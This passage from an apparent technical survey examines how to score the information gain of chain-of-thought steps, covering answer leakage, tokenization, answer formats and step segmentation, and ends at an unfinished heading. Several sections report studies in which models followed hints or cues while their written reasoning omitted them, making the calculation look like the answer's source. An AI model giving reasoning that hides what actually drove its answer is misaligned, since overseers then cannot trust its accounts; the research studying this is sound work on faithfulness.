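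Resampling avoids strange text because the model writes every continuation itself. But the model may write the same idea again, so removing a sentence doesn't always remove its content. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures how many times researchers have to intervene before an idea stops returning, and estimates what changes when the idea is absent from the entire chain. This tests content better than deleting one sentence does. The test is difficult when the model almost always returns to the same idea, because few chains lack it, and corrupting the step may then be the only practical option.

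### Gain from giving away the answer

A step can make an answer much more probable without helping the model find it. The sentence that only stated the minimum value of 16 is an example, because a scorer can copy the answer from it.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, study an extreme case, in which a model sees the answer before it writes the reasoning. Developers produce training data this way when they have questions and good answers but no worked solutions. One of the paper's measures, probabilistic anchoring, is the gain of the whole chain as a share of the answer's initial surprisal:

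anchoring = [log p(A | Q, R) − log p(A | Q)] / [−log p(A | Q)]

Here Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. The log-probabilities are averaged over the answer's tokens, and anchoring scores below 0 are set to 0 and those above 1 to 1. The pen chain lowered the answer's surprisal from 4 bits to 1, so its anchoring is 0.75. Peng and colleagues interpret a very high score as a sign that the reasoning encodes the answer, but they acknowledge that valid reasoning also makes the answer more predictable.

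To raise the score without adding any reasoning, researchers appended neutral filler to an ordinary chain, followed by words from the answer in no particular order. These words make the answer easier for a scorer to predict, but they don't help derive it. A high gain can therefore result from leaking the answer.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer barely helped. On scales adjusted for comparison, the strongest such instruction lowered word overlap with the answer from 41.9 to 40.5 and probabilistic anchoring from 52.3 to 49.4. But the measure of how much seeing the answer helps predict the next token of the reasoning rose from 47.5 to 52.7. The paper compares this to people who think of a white bear because someone has told them not to. A simpler possibility is that avoiding certain words also makes the text depend on the answer. Either way, searching for the answer's words is a poor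 way to rule out leakage.

When the model wrote an abstract outline first, probabilistic anchoring fell to 40.8. Qwen3-8B scored 56.3 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended responses, after training on these chains, compared with 50.8 after training on ordinary answer-aware chains. So the chains with lower information gain were better training data here, but the outlines also changed other things about the chains, so the lower gain may not have caused the improvement.

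### Routes that bypass the reasoning

Even a chain without leakage may not influence the answer, because the model can still read the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two paths from the prompt to the answer, one that goes through the reasoning and one that skips it.

- Reasoning is *sufficient* if someone can determine the answer from it.
- It is *complete* if the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known.
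- It is *necessary* if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Information gain comes closest to measuring whether reasoning is sufficient for an answer, but reasoning can be sufficient without being necessary. In one experiment, a small model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them in its reasoning. The written calculation could therefore look like the source of an answer that came from the guess.

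The researchers tried to measure necessity by preventing the model from attending to its chain of thought while it answered. They computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities with the chain, p(A | P, C), and without it, p(A | P), where P is the prompt and C is the chain. If the chain makes the model almost certain of one answer, this divergence is nearly equal to the chain's total information gain toward that answer.

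One test of the necessity score used science questions where adding a hint changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B should therefore have had the higher necessity score, but it had the lower one. A different measure, based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the reasoning's internal representation, ranked the models as expected. This is weak support for the sensitivity measure, because with only two models it had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The necessity score's incorrect ranking is still a reason for caution about using total information gain to measure reliance.

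Rollouts can reveal some bypassing. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B questions about who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. At least one step was consequential in 58% of chains without the cue, but in only 15% with it. When given the cue, the model agreed with it 95% of the time. The cue had apparently fixed most answers before the reasoning began. But as with the chains that were likely to succeed from the start, rollouts alone can't show whether the model still needed the reasoning to reach its answer.

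### What a separate scorer can show

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with an outside model that reads only the reasoning. This is a sensible way to test whether the text contains enough to determine the answer, because the hidden knowledge of the model that wrote it can't contribute. They point out that this test doesn't show whether the original model relied on the text.

An outside model may also work out the answer itself. *Reasoning Theater* addresses this by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash which option the writer will eventually choose. Gemini is instructed not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" if it doesn't name an option. Asking for the writer's choice is more appropriate than asking for the correct answer, but an instruction can't guarantee that the model ignores what it knows. A scorer that only supplies answer probabilities gets no such instruction.

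Scores from a different model can also be too high or too low. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of chains from Qwen3-32B, and as little as 20% of a chain let the smaller model solve problems it had previously failed. The same text may have made no difference to Qwen3-32B if that model could already produce those steps reliably. Du and colleagues make a similar point about Math-Shepherd, which can use one model to continue another's chain, so they sample all their rollouts from the model that wrote the chain.

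Suppose the pen problem comes with a note giving the answer as 28.80 dollars, and the model writes a correct calculation without mentioning the note. A scorer that isn't given the note could credit the calculation with 3 bits. With the note, the model might have given the answer a probability of 99% from the start, leaving almost nothing for the calculation to add. To find out whether the model used the calculation anyway, someone would have to change it and see whether the model still answers 28.80.

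## How do tokenization and answer length change the score?

A program called a tokenizer splits the answer 28.80 into tokens, and a language model assigns probabilities to those tokens rather than to the string of characters.

There are usually several ways to split a string into tokens. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the tokens a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, in which the string "cab" can be one token, two (ca/b or c/ab) or three (c/a/b). A standard tokenizer always produces the same split for a given string, called the canonical tokenization, and researchers normally treat its probability as the probability of the string.

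Tokenizers also split numbers differently. Some give each digit its own token, while others combine up to three digits. The number 28.80 may therefore be three tokens (28, the decimal point and 80) for one scorer and five for another.

### Answers with several tokens

In an invented example, a customer buys two items for $12.25 and $30.10. The correct total is 42.35, which the scorer splits into "42" and ".35". The first reasoning step adds the dollars, and the second adds the cents. To score the second token, the researcher supplies the correct first token, a practice called teacher forcing.

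| | Probability of "42" | Probability of ".35" after "42" | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are three common ways to turn these probabilities into a gain.

| Score | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed over the answer's tokens | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Divided by the number of tokens | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
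| First token only | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The summed score is the step information gain defined at the start. The first-token score misses the second step completely, even though that step doubled the probability of the correct answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, scores the whole answer to avoid this problem.

A first-token score can also be high for a mistaken step. If a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the correct price in the pen problem, 28.80, starts with the same token as 21.60, the price after a 40% discount. A step that wrongly takes off 40% would make "2" more likely and so raise the score. In multiple-choice questions, the answer is usually a single letter, so all three scores are the same.

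### Comparing steps, answers and problems

If every step has the same target answer and the same scorer, length normalization divides all the gains by the same number, so their ranking and signs stay the same. *GeneralThinker* (2026), which trains models with the summed log-probability of the correct answer, likewise treats higher values as better for a fixed question and answer. First-token scores preserve the ranking only if the steps hardly change the probabilities of the answer's later tokens.

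Length normalization is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). *RLPR* (2025), another training method, uses the ordinary average instead. The paper reports that the geometric mean varied too much and was too sensitive to small differences such as synonyms, because one improbable token can pull it close to zero.

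Using the ordinary average of the token probabilities can change the ranking of steps, even within one problem. Suppose the answer has two tokens. One step raises the probability of the first token from 0.001 to 0.1, and the next step raises the probability of the second from 0.5 to 0.9. The first step ranks higher by summed gain, with 6.6 bits against 0.8, but the second ranks higher by average probability, which rises by 0.05 at the first step and 0.2 at the second. The ordinary average may be a good training reward, but it does not measure how many times more likely the answer became.

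Length normalization can give the contrastive score the wrong sign, because that score compares answers that may differ in length. Suppose that a step makes a correct three-token answer eight times as likely and a wrong one-token answer four times as likely. The summed gains are 3 and 2 bits, so the contrastive score is +1, which matches the shift in odds toward the correct answer. Per token, the gains are 1 and 2 bits, so the score is −1 and the helpful step is scored as harmful.

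Neither the summed nor the per-token score is ideal for comparing different problems. If a ten-token answer depends entirely on its first token, a step that doubles that token's probability gains 1 bit in total but only 0.1 bits per token. The same improvement to a one-token answer would score 1 bit both ways, so length normalization makes the step in the longer answer look less useful. But summing can exaggerate small changes. If a step makes each token of a 100-token answer just 1% more likely, perhaps by matching its style, the summed gain is 1.4 bits. A single threshold for "uninformative" steps therefore means different things for short and long answers under either score.

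For long answers, it's also important to work with logarithms. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that the probability of a long reference answer can vanish. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 1/2 each have a joint probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can't represent that probability, but it can represent the equivalent surprisal of 200 bits.

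### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Suppose two scorers both raise the probability of the answer 28.80 from 1/8 to 1, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into five. The total gain is 3 bits for both, but the gain per token is 1 bit for the first scorer and 0.6 bits for the second, only because their tokenizers differ. Comparing only the first tokens is even worse, because one scorer's first token is "28" and the other's is "2".

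A better approach is to divide by a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) divides by the number of space-separated words, and Chirkova and colleagues divide by the number of characters. For short answers, the summed gain is usually enough if both models have the same target string.

### Where the answer begins

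Many tokenizers attach a space to the start of the next word, so "D" and " D" are different tokens. After the prompt "Answer:", a researcher can either look up the probability of " D" or add the space to the prompt and look up "D". *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared these choices for 15 models. Looking up " D" was more accurate, by up to 11% for Qwen 2.5 72B on one dataset. On MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, most differences were under 3 percentage points, but they changed which model ranked first.

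No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested how tokenization affects the scores of reasoning steps. *Mind the Gap* comes closest because it also measured Llama 3.1 8B after a chain of thought. Attaching the space to the answer letter raised accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9% without reasoning, but only from 69.6% to 70.1% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of the space therefore seems to shrink as the model reasons. If so, subtracting an early probability from a later one won't cancel the effect, and part of the measured gain may come from the formatting.

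The choice made no difference when the options had numbers instead of letters, because the tokenizer kept the space separate from the digit either way.

A more serious problem arises when a prompt ends in the middle of a token the model would normally write. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-2 with the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The next word, "one", had a probability of 0.98. When the prompt ended with a space, the probability fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, a loss of about 21 bits. During training, that space was nearly always part of the token " one", so a separate space was strong evidence that some other text would follow.

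Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, tested prompts that end naturally but still cut a token in two. In English, ending the prompt with a complete word and no trailing space mostly avoids the problem. But in Chinese, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer, and in code, 16% to 68% of the boundaries after punctuation marks did.

The researchers asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the first part of the repetition. When that part ended inside a token, the models continued correctly only 4% to 27% of the time, compared with 85% to nearly 100% when it ended at a token boundary. In code, ending inside a token lowered Qwen3-32B's log-probability for the correct next token by about 7.5 nats, making that token about 1,800 times less likely. Larger models did no better, possibly because they had learned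 more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text.

This matters for step scores because the models gave the correct continuation very little probability even though the full text was already in the prompt, much as the answer is already in a chain that has just stated it. A badly placed cut could therefore hide the gain from even the most informative step. Using the same answer prompt after every step doesn't solve this, because the cut may lower the probability by a different amount each time.

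*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to replace a model's answer with the correct one without cutting through a token. The answer follows an opening tag, and the tag's final angle bracket might merge with the answer's first character into one token. The researchers therefore cut the text just before the bracket, where no token in standard vocabularies crosses the cut.

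### Where the answer ends

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the chance that the model's text starts with those tokens, whether or not the answer ends there. The probability of "28" can therefore include cases where the model writes "28.80". Oh and Schuler (2024) prove in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than 1. For example, if "28" has a probability of 0.6 and "28.80" has a probability of 0.5, their sum is 1.1.

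However, the score leaves out some longer strings. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that a small Llama model gave "processing" a probability of 0.788 after "natural language" but "processin" only 0.00001, although every text that starts with "processing" also starts with "processin". The model writes "processing" as one token, so its probability doesn't count toward "processin". Similarly, if 288 is a single token, the score of "28" may include 28.80 but not 288.

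The simplest solution is to score the answer together with whatever marks its end, such as a closing bracket or a line break. This is especially important for a contrastive score when a wrong answer is the beginning of the correct one.

### Adding up every tokenization

The full probability of a string is the sum over all its tokenizations:

p(string) = Σ p(tokenization)

Cao and Rimell argued that researchers should evaluate language models with this sum, which they estimated by sampling. For models trained on news text, including other tokenizations lowered perplexity by up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts and by much less on news.

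Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM on 800-token texts. The log-likelihood of the canonical tokenization was usually within 0.5% of the estimated log-likelihood over all tokenizations, but the gap reached 2% on transcribed speech.

Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, proved that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. No efficient method is known for that problem. Their estimates of the sum were usually very close to the canonical probability, including for short answers to science questions.

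These results are reassuring, but they mostly concern ordinary text and older models. A 0.5% error in the log-likelihood of a long text can be larger than the gain from one step. GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia was 0.005 bits per character, or about 18 bits over 3,600 characters. Most words added almost nothing to the gap, but rare words added a lot. In Geh and colleagues' test, the canonical tokenization of "Hypnopaturist" had only 0.04% of the word's probability, an error of 11 bits.

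A step score is the difference between two log-probabilities, so what matters is whether the error changes. Let c be the canonical tokenization's share of the string's full probability. Then

measured gain = true gain + log(c after the step / c before it)

If c is 0.9 both before and after the step, the error cancels. If c rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the measured gain is 0.14 bits too high. That error is small compared with the gain from a decisive calculation, but large for a step whose true gain is 0.05 bits. A change like this is most likely when a step states the answer. Cao and Rimell found that a repeated word was much easier to predict if it had the same tokenization as before, so stating the answer in its canonical tokenization probably raises c.

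The gap may also be larger in newer models. Vieira and colleagues found that including other tokenizations lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average surprisal on a Wikipedia sample from 0.66 to 0.53 bits per byte, a drop of about 19%. The sample was only 4,000 bytes long and had unusual spacing around punctuation, which may explain part of the difference.

### Converting tokens to characters

Vieira and colleagues use this approach to calculate probabilities for characters. For any string, they look for every token sequence whose text starts with that string and that would no longer cover it without its last token. The total probability of these sequences is the chance that the model's text begins with the string. The probability of an answer is then

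p(answer | prefix) = p(prefix followed by answer) / p(prefix)

This removes the effects of leading spaces and of prompts that end inside a token, and it gives models with different tokenizers a common unit. The answer still needs an end marker, because 28.80 is also the beginning of 28.805.

The string "Hello, worl" has 36,608 such token sequences, but one of them has 98% of the probability. The method therefore keeps only the most likely sequences as it reads the text. Keeping about eight was enough for good accuracy, and Llama 3.1 8B then processed 27 bytes per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, a 10,000-character chain would take about six minutes.

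To score steps, a researcher could keep the tokens the model wrote in its reasoning and convert only the answer prompt and the answer. Converting 40 characters would take about a second and a half per step. The researcher could also test directly how far off the usual token scores are by comparing both versions on the same chains.

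## How does the way the answer is asked for and written change the score?

A model can answer the pen problem correctly by writing 28.80, $28.80, 28.8 or "28 dollars and 80 cents", so even an exact probability for the string 28.80 isn't the probability of a correct answer. If the problem comes with four options, the model may only have to write C. The same step can get different scores depending on which of these forms the scorer uses.

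| Form of the answer | What the scorer reads | Renormalized over a list? | What a step can change without changing which answer the model favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Probability of one token | Often | How ready the model is to write a letter |
| Full option text | Probability of all the option's tokens | Sometimes | How close the chain's wording is to the option's |
| Short free answer | Probability of a reference string | Usually not | Units, number format, extra words |
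| Long open answer | Log-probability of a reference text, often per token | Usually not | Style, order, length, synonyms |

Renormalizing means dividing each candidate's probability by the total for all the candidates, so that they sum to 1.

A scorer that assigns probabilities to option letters must also match the answer to its letter. If 28.80 is option C, a weak scorer might still give C a probability of 1/4 after the chain has reached 28.80. The next step, "That is option C," would then get all the credit.

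Free-form answers can change form without becoming less correct. *SanSi* (2026) describes a text generator that learned to write longer answers during training. In one version, exact matches with the reference fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, while the share of answers a grader accepted went from 37.0% to 37.5%. Another version wrote "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". A reasoning step that made answers longer in this way would lower the reference string's score even though the model was just as likely to be right.

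### One number written two ways

In an invented example, the correct answer is one half, and the scorer gives "0.5" and "1/2" a probability of 0.2 each. The next step does a useful calculation in fractions.

| Target | Probability before | Probability after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0.5" | 0.2 | 0.05 | −2 bits |
| "1/2" | 0.2 | 0.75 | +1.9 bits |
| Either one | 0.4 | 0.8 | +1 bit |

The step doubled the chance of a correct answer, a gain of 1 bit, but a researcher whose answer key contains only "0.5" would record a loss of 2 bits. As with alternative tokenizations, the error comes from a change in the string's share of the total, which here is the probability of all valid answers. The share of "0.5" fell from 1/2 to 1/16, which lowers the score by 3 bits and turns the 1-bit gain into a 2-bit loss.

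### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice questions. One example asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The best option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model that sees only the question is more likely to write "Bathtub", which is also right but isn't listed. "Bathtub" takes probability away from "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong option with a more common name can end up with a higher probability.

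They proposed dividing by how likely each option is without the question:

score = log p(option | question) − log p(option | short task phrase)

The task phrase might be only "the answer is:". A rare phrase such as "Whirlpool bath" has a low probability in both terms, so its rarity largely cancels. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method had the best or equal-best accuracy on 10 of the 16 test sets, and with most of the smaller models it did so on more than 10. On OpenBookQA, the largest model's accuracy rose from 33.2% with plain probabilities to 58.0%. The method did worse than others on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation of a passage. Holtzman and colleagues think the coherence of each continuation matters more there than its fit with the passage.

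They also removed the competition directly by reversing some questions. They compared how likely "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" each made the sentence "the bar closed", instead of comparing the probabilities of the two reasons after "The bar closed because". All the methods then scored the same string and gave identical results. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original order but left it at about −12 in the reversed order.

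The correction has the same form as a step's information gain, but uses the task phrase in place of the earlier prefix. Step scores therefore already cancel a constant disadvantage, and are wrong only when a step changes the share, as the fractions did.

### How much probability is off the list?

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows how to put an upper limit on the effect of competition between different ways of writing the same answer. If the listed options have a total probability of M, other ways of writing them can have at most 1 − M. Suppose that "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so the model's choice would stay the same.

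The same reasoning puts limits on a step's true gain. If the correct option rises from 0.40 to 0.80 while the wrong ones together fall from 0.55 to 0.15, other forms of the correct answer can add at most 0.05 each time. The true gain is then between 0.83 and 1.09 bits, close to the measured 1 bit. When most of the probability is outside the listed options, the limits are too wide to be useful.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. When the prompt contained one solved example and lettered options, every model assigned the letters a total probability close to 100%. Higher total probability didn't always come with higher accuracy. The two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, did well only when the prompt included the options, but curie and OPT 30B were most accurate when it left them out, which was also when the options' total probability was lowest.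 Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally made the two strongest models less accurate.

These models are all old, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. But the difference between putting probability on the listed answers and choosing the correct one still matters for step scores.

### Option letters or option texts

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) examined these choices for newer base models in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*. They tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion, at many points during pretraining. They considered an evaluation good if its scores rose with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. They compared pairs of evaluations that differed in one choice and averaged how often each option won on these three criteria.

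| Choice | 2 billion parameters | 7 to 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Show only the question, score the option texts | 76% | 61% |
| List the options, score their letters | 20% | 38% |
| Use the probability of the correct answer, not renormalized | 93% | 63% |
| Use accuracy | 6% | 37% |

Small models had apparently not yet learned to answer with letters. A hybrid method that lists the options but scores their text instead of their letters worked best for the larger models in Norwegian.

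For the small models, dividing log-probabilities by the number of characters won a slim majority (55%) of its comparisons. The correction from *Surface Form Competition* won 66% of its comparisons on separating small models from chance, but only 18% on steady improvement. For the larger models, its win rate on separation from chance fell to 17%.

These choices can reverse a conclusion. Two evaluations that differed in several of them ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. But Qian and colleagues call the differences between model sizes only suggestive, because they had just three larger models. Their criteria are also better suited to comparing models than to scoring steps. An unrenormalized probability can rise steadily during training partly because the model is learning what an answer looks like. This is useful for tracking pretraining but would add error to a step score.

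### The words before the answer

The prompt that ends the reasoning also varies. *FREAK* (2026), which tests models that interpret images, adds "So I will choose" after each sentence. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) gives "Therefore, the answer is" as an example. *GeneralThinker* replaces the model's answer with the correct one in the box that marks the final result of a mathematical solution. For GPT-OSS-120B, *Reasoning Theater* closes the thinking section and opens a data field named "answer".

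A prompt can distort the gain if it fits some prefixes better than others. "Therefore, the answer is" reads naturally after a calculation but oddly right after a question. The first step might then get a high score whatever its content, because it gives "therefore" something to refer to.

Prompt wording had a large effect on early models. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts for deciding whether a film review was positive. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 72.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points between prompts. Qian and colleagues found that using several prompts worked better than using one, at both model sizes. Neither result measures how wording affects step scores, where part of the effect should cancel out.

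### STEP and the probability of a letter

*STEP* uses the lettered form to predict whether a model's answer is correct when no answer key is available. After each line of the chain, the researchers add the "Final Answer:" prompt and read the logits of the option letters. They convert these to probabilities that sum to 1 over the letters:

q(option) = exp(logit of option) / sum of exp(logit) over all the options

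They then average the probability of the letter the model eventually chose across the steps, which measures average confidence rather than a gain. One version weights all steps equally, and another gives step i of T a weight of exp(β·i/T), so a larger β gives later steps more weight.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the range of AUCs across the four sets for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

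| Score | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the tokens the model wrote | 0.54–0.59 | 0.49–0.54 |
| Share of steps at which the chosen letter was in the lead | 0.65–0.79 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Average probability of the chosen letter | 0.75–0.84 | 0.81–0.92 |
| The same, favoring later steps | 0.76–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

Using probabilities instead of counting which letter was most probable improved the AUC in every case, which is good evidence that the size of the probability matters. However, counting was slightly better at picking out wrong answers on one of the four sets, for both models.

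The evidence that the whole trajectory matters is weaker. The AUC rose with β and leveled off once β reached about 5 to 10. In a five-step chain with β = 10, the last step has 86% of the weight, so a single reading after that step might do almost as well. The entropy baseline doesn't test this, because it measures entropy over all the text the model wrote, not the model's confidence in the letter.

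The method in *STEP* works only if every candidate answer starts with a different token. The paper also restricts it to questions with a fixed list of answers.

### Credit for the expected format

Renormalizing over the answer letters prevents a step from getting credit just for raising the probability of all the letters together. Suppose that before a step, a scorer gives the four letters a total probability of 10%, half of it on the correct one. The step is "I need to pick one of the four options." It raises the total to 80%, still with half on the correct letter. The correct letter's probability has risen from 5% to 40%, a gain of 3 bits, although the step gives no information about which option is right. With renormalization, the correct letter's probability is 50% both before and after the step, so the gain is zero.

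The plain gain is always the sum of two parts:

gain = gain in the list's total probability + gain in the correct answer's share of the list

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the first part can be large. When they gave models the MMLU options without the question, the options' total probability rose from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that probability by only 3 percentage points, but it raised accuracy by 12 points, twice as much as the options did.

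Renormalizing can also miss a step that leads the model to an answer that isn't on the list, because the listed shares still sum to 1 and may hardly change. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, include an option to abstain, which can take up the probability of unlisted answers. Their method trains models to collect evidence from long documents and rewards each piece by how much it raises the correct answer's log-probability. Renormalizing over the correct answer, several similar wrong ones and the abstention raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 43.5% to only 44.1%, which they considered too small a gain to justify writing the extra answers. The list may matter less in their setting because a passage from a document is less likely than a reasoning step to mention the form of the answer.

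A closing line that repeats the answer still gets credit after renormalizing. Garcia (2026, *The Last Word Often Wins*) corrupted the last third of solutions to GSM8K problems and had Qwen2.5-3B answer from them. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with "The answer is" and the result, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line and kept the reasoning.

Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line 63% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion) and about 1% for a Qwen model (32 billion). He measured accuracy, not step scores, but a small scorer would probably give such a line far too much credit or blame. A stronger scorer should be less affected.

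### What the remedies cost

Adding up the probabilities of all valid answers solves the problem of "0.5" and "1/2". A program can list the usual ways to write a number, and the scorer can then measure the probability of each after every step. As before, each string needs an end marker. The scorer must add the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because averaging the two strings' gains would give about −0.05 bits instead of +1.

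Names and phrases are harder because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, the full set of equivalent answers is rarely known. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* allows several equivalent reference answers in its definition, but its main experiments use only the standard one.

Averaging over several prompts reduces the influence of any one wording. Lee and colleagues used four, which requires four times as many readings. Averaging doesn't help if "0.5" is the answer scored in every reading and a step has made the model prefer fractions.

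Comparing the correct answer with wrong ones can fix this, but only if the wrong answers have the same form as the correct one. In the one-half example, wrong answers have a total probability of 0.6 before the step and 0.2 after it. Suppose decimals make up half of that total before the step and 1/16 after it, the same shares as for the correct answer. The probability of wrong decimals then falls from 0.3 to 0.0125, a change of −4.6 bits. Subtracting this from the −2 bits for "0.5" gives +2.6 bits, which is exactly the change in the log odds of a correct answer. But the wrong fractions change by only −0.7 bits, so comparing "0.5" with them gives −1.3 bits, and the helpful step still looks harmful.

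Sampling doesn't need a list of forms. The model answers many times after each step, and a program or another model groups the answers that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, an uncertainty measure introduced by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, works this way. Twenty samples at each of ten steps would take 200 generated answers, while *STEP* needs ten readings and generates nothing. The grouping is also sometimes wrong, and rare answers may never appear. If the correct answer has a probability of 1/16, twenty samples miss it 28% of the time. Its estimated log-probability is then minus infinity, so the gain of the next step can't be calculated. Such misses are most likely early in a chain, when the correct answer is still improbable.

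Renormalizing over the letters is sensible for multiple-choice questions, provided the scorer handles letters well. For numbers, adding up the probabilities of the common forms takes little compute. Sampling makes more sense for short answers in words, because nobody can list their forms in advance.

### Questions without a single target answer

Some questions have several correct answers with different meanings. For example, a model asked for a prime number between 20 and 30 can answer 23 or 29. If the answer key has only 29, a step that correctly shows that 23 is prime will probably score as a mistake. Adding up the probabilities of both answers is the remedy here too. For programs and database queries, researchers can test sampled answers instead, as in the net-gain method.

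No list or test covers every good summary, translation, essay or piece of advice. Gao and Marttinen avoided this problem in part of their training data by having a language model convert long answers into short lists of keywords or alternative names. They discarded any question whose answer couldn't be made short and unambiguous. This is reasonable for training, but it leaves out the questions for which the score is hardest to define. For example, two good plans for an essay can lead to very different texts, so a step that chooses one plan will lower the probability of a reference essay that follows the other.

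## How does the division of the text into steps change the score?

A scorer computes the answer's probability only at the boundaries between steps, so the changes a researcher can see depend on where those boundaries fall. Two researchers with the same chain, scorer and target answer can disagree about which step was misleading, or whether any was, just because they divided the text differently.

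### Segmentation rules

| Rule | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Works on any prose and gives precise locations | Needs many readings and handles formulas and lists poorly |
| Single line breaks | A prompt can ask for one step per line | A formula on its own line becomes a step |
| Blank lines | Usually keep a thought together | Fail if the model doesn't leave any |
| Numbered steps ("Step 1:") | Follow the model's own outline | Many models don't number their steps |
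| Marker words ("However", "Wait") | Often show a change of direction | Also occur in the middle of a thought |
| Fixed number of tokens | Steps have equal length | Cuts through sentences and calculations |
| Model confidence | Doesn't depend on layout | Boundaries change with the model |
| A second model | Can follow the meaning | Costs more and may be inconsistent |

Researchers often split long chains into steps at blank lines. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) labeled each paragraph of a large set of chains with the kinds of thinking it contained, such as deduction or self-checking. They gave exactly one label to 82.2% of the paragraphs, which is some evidence for treating a paragraph as one unit of thought. But a paragraph labeled only as deduction can still contain five calculations, one of them wrong.

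The confidence rule starts a new step wherever the model gave its next token a low probability. Some of these places mark decisions, such as the choice of a method, but others mark only choices of wording, which have no effect on the answer.

### What stays the same and what changes

The gains add up to the same total wherever the step boundaries fall, but almost everything else changes, as three ways of dividing the pen problem show.

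| Division | Gains (bits) | Total | Steps without a positive gain | Lowest gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate steps | 2, 0, −1, 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Steps 3 and 4 merged | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Steps 1 and 2 merged, 3 and 4 merged | 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Merging the misleading remark with its correction hides the mistake, so the chain in the last row looks flawless. Merging can also make a chain look worse, since two neighboring steps that score −1 each become one step that scores −2. The average gain is the total divided by the number of steps, so it adds no information about the reasoning.

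Splitting a calculation into small steps can make all of it appear uninformative. If a calculation worth 1 bit takes up ten sentences that contribute similar amounts, each sentence gains about 0.1 bits. All ten would then fall below a threshold of 0.2 bits.

Locations and percentages also depend on where the text is divided into steps. Suppose a chain has two paragraphs of ten sentences each, and the forced answer is correct from the third sentence onward. The redundancy measure in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* gives 85% redundancy when the steps are sentences and 50% when they are paragraphs.

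Merging steps can also change the shape of a trajectory by hiding rises in uncertainty. If the scorer's uncertainty rises in one sentence and falls in the next, it may still fall over the paragraph as a whole. Merging can't create a rise, because if uncertainty falls at every sentence, it also falls at every paragraph.

### The claim that steady progress predicts correctness

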